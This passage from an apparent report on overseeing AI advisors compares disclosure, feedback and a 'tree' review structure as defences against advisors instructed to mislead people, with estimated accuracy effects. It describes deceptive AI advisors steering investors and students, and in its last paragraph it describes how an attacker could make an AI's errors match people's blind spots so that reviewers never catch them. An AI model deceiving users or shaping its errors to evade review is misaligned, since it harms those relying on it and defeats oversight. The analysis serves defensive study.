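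### Honest errors and deliberate deception

In these studies of warnings, judging first, tutorials, explanations and the tree, the researchers either fixed the advisor's errors in advance or used the ordinary mistakes of real models. None of the studies used an advisor that chose its errors to mislead people.

Experiments have tested two other remedies, disclosure and feedback, against advisors instructed to mislead. Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference in the fund experiment. Feedback helped students resist a chatbot with a bad record but not one with a good record, and it did not stop one version of the trivia AI from lowering scores.

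The tree should have one advantage over these remedies, because the people in it never see the AI's arguments. A rough estimate of the effect can be made from the fund experiment, assuming that the second person faces the same choice as the first and is as accurate as other investors in that position. If the AI always promoted the worse provider, the tree's choice would be right about 49% of the time, compared with 34% for investors who talked to the chatbot. If the AI always promoted the better provider, the tree's choice would be right about 78% of the time, compared with 87% for investors who talked to the chatbot. By this estimate, keeping people away from the AI's arguments would reduce the harm from a persuasive deceiver, but it would also lose some of the benefit from an honest advisor.

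The tree could also help an organisation notice that its advisor has changed. In the 1,000-question example, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 80% to 40% would raise the number of disagreements from 380 to 540, which managers could see without knowing any of the right answers. An attacker who spoiled only a few recommendations would barely change that number. If the attacker could predict which cases people would get wrong, they could make the AI give the same wrong answers, and no second person would review those cases.
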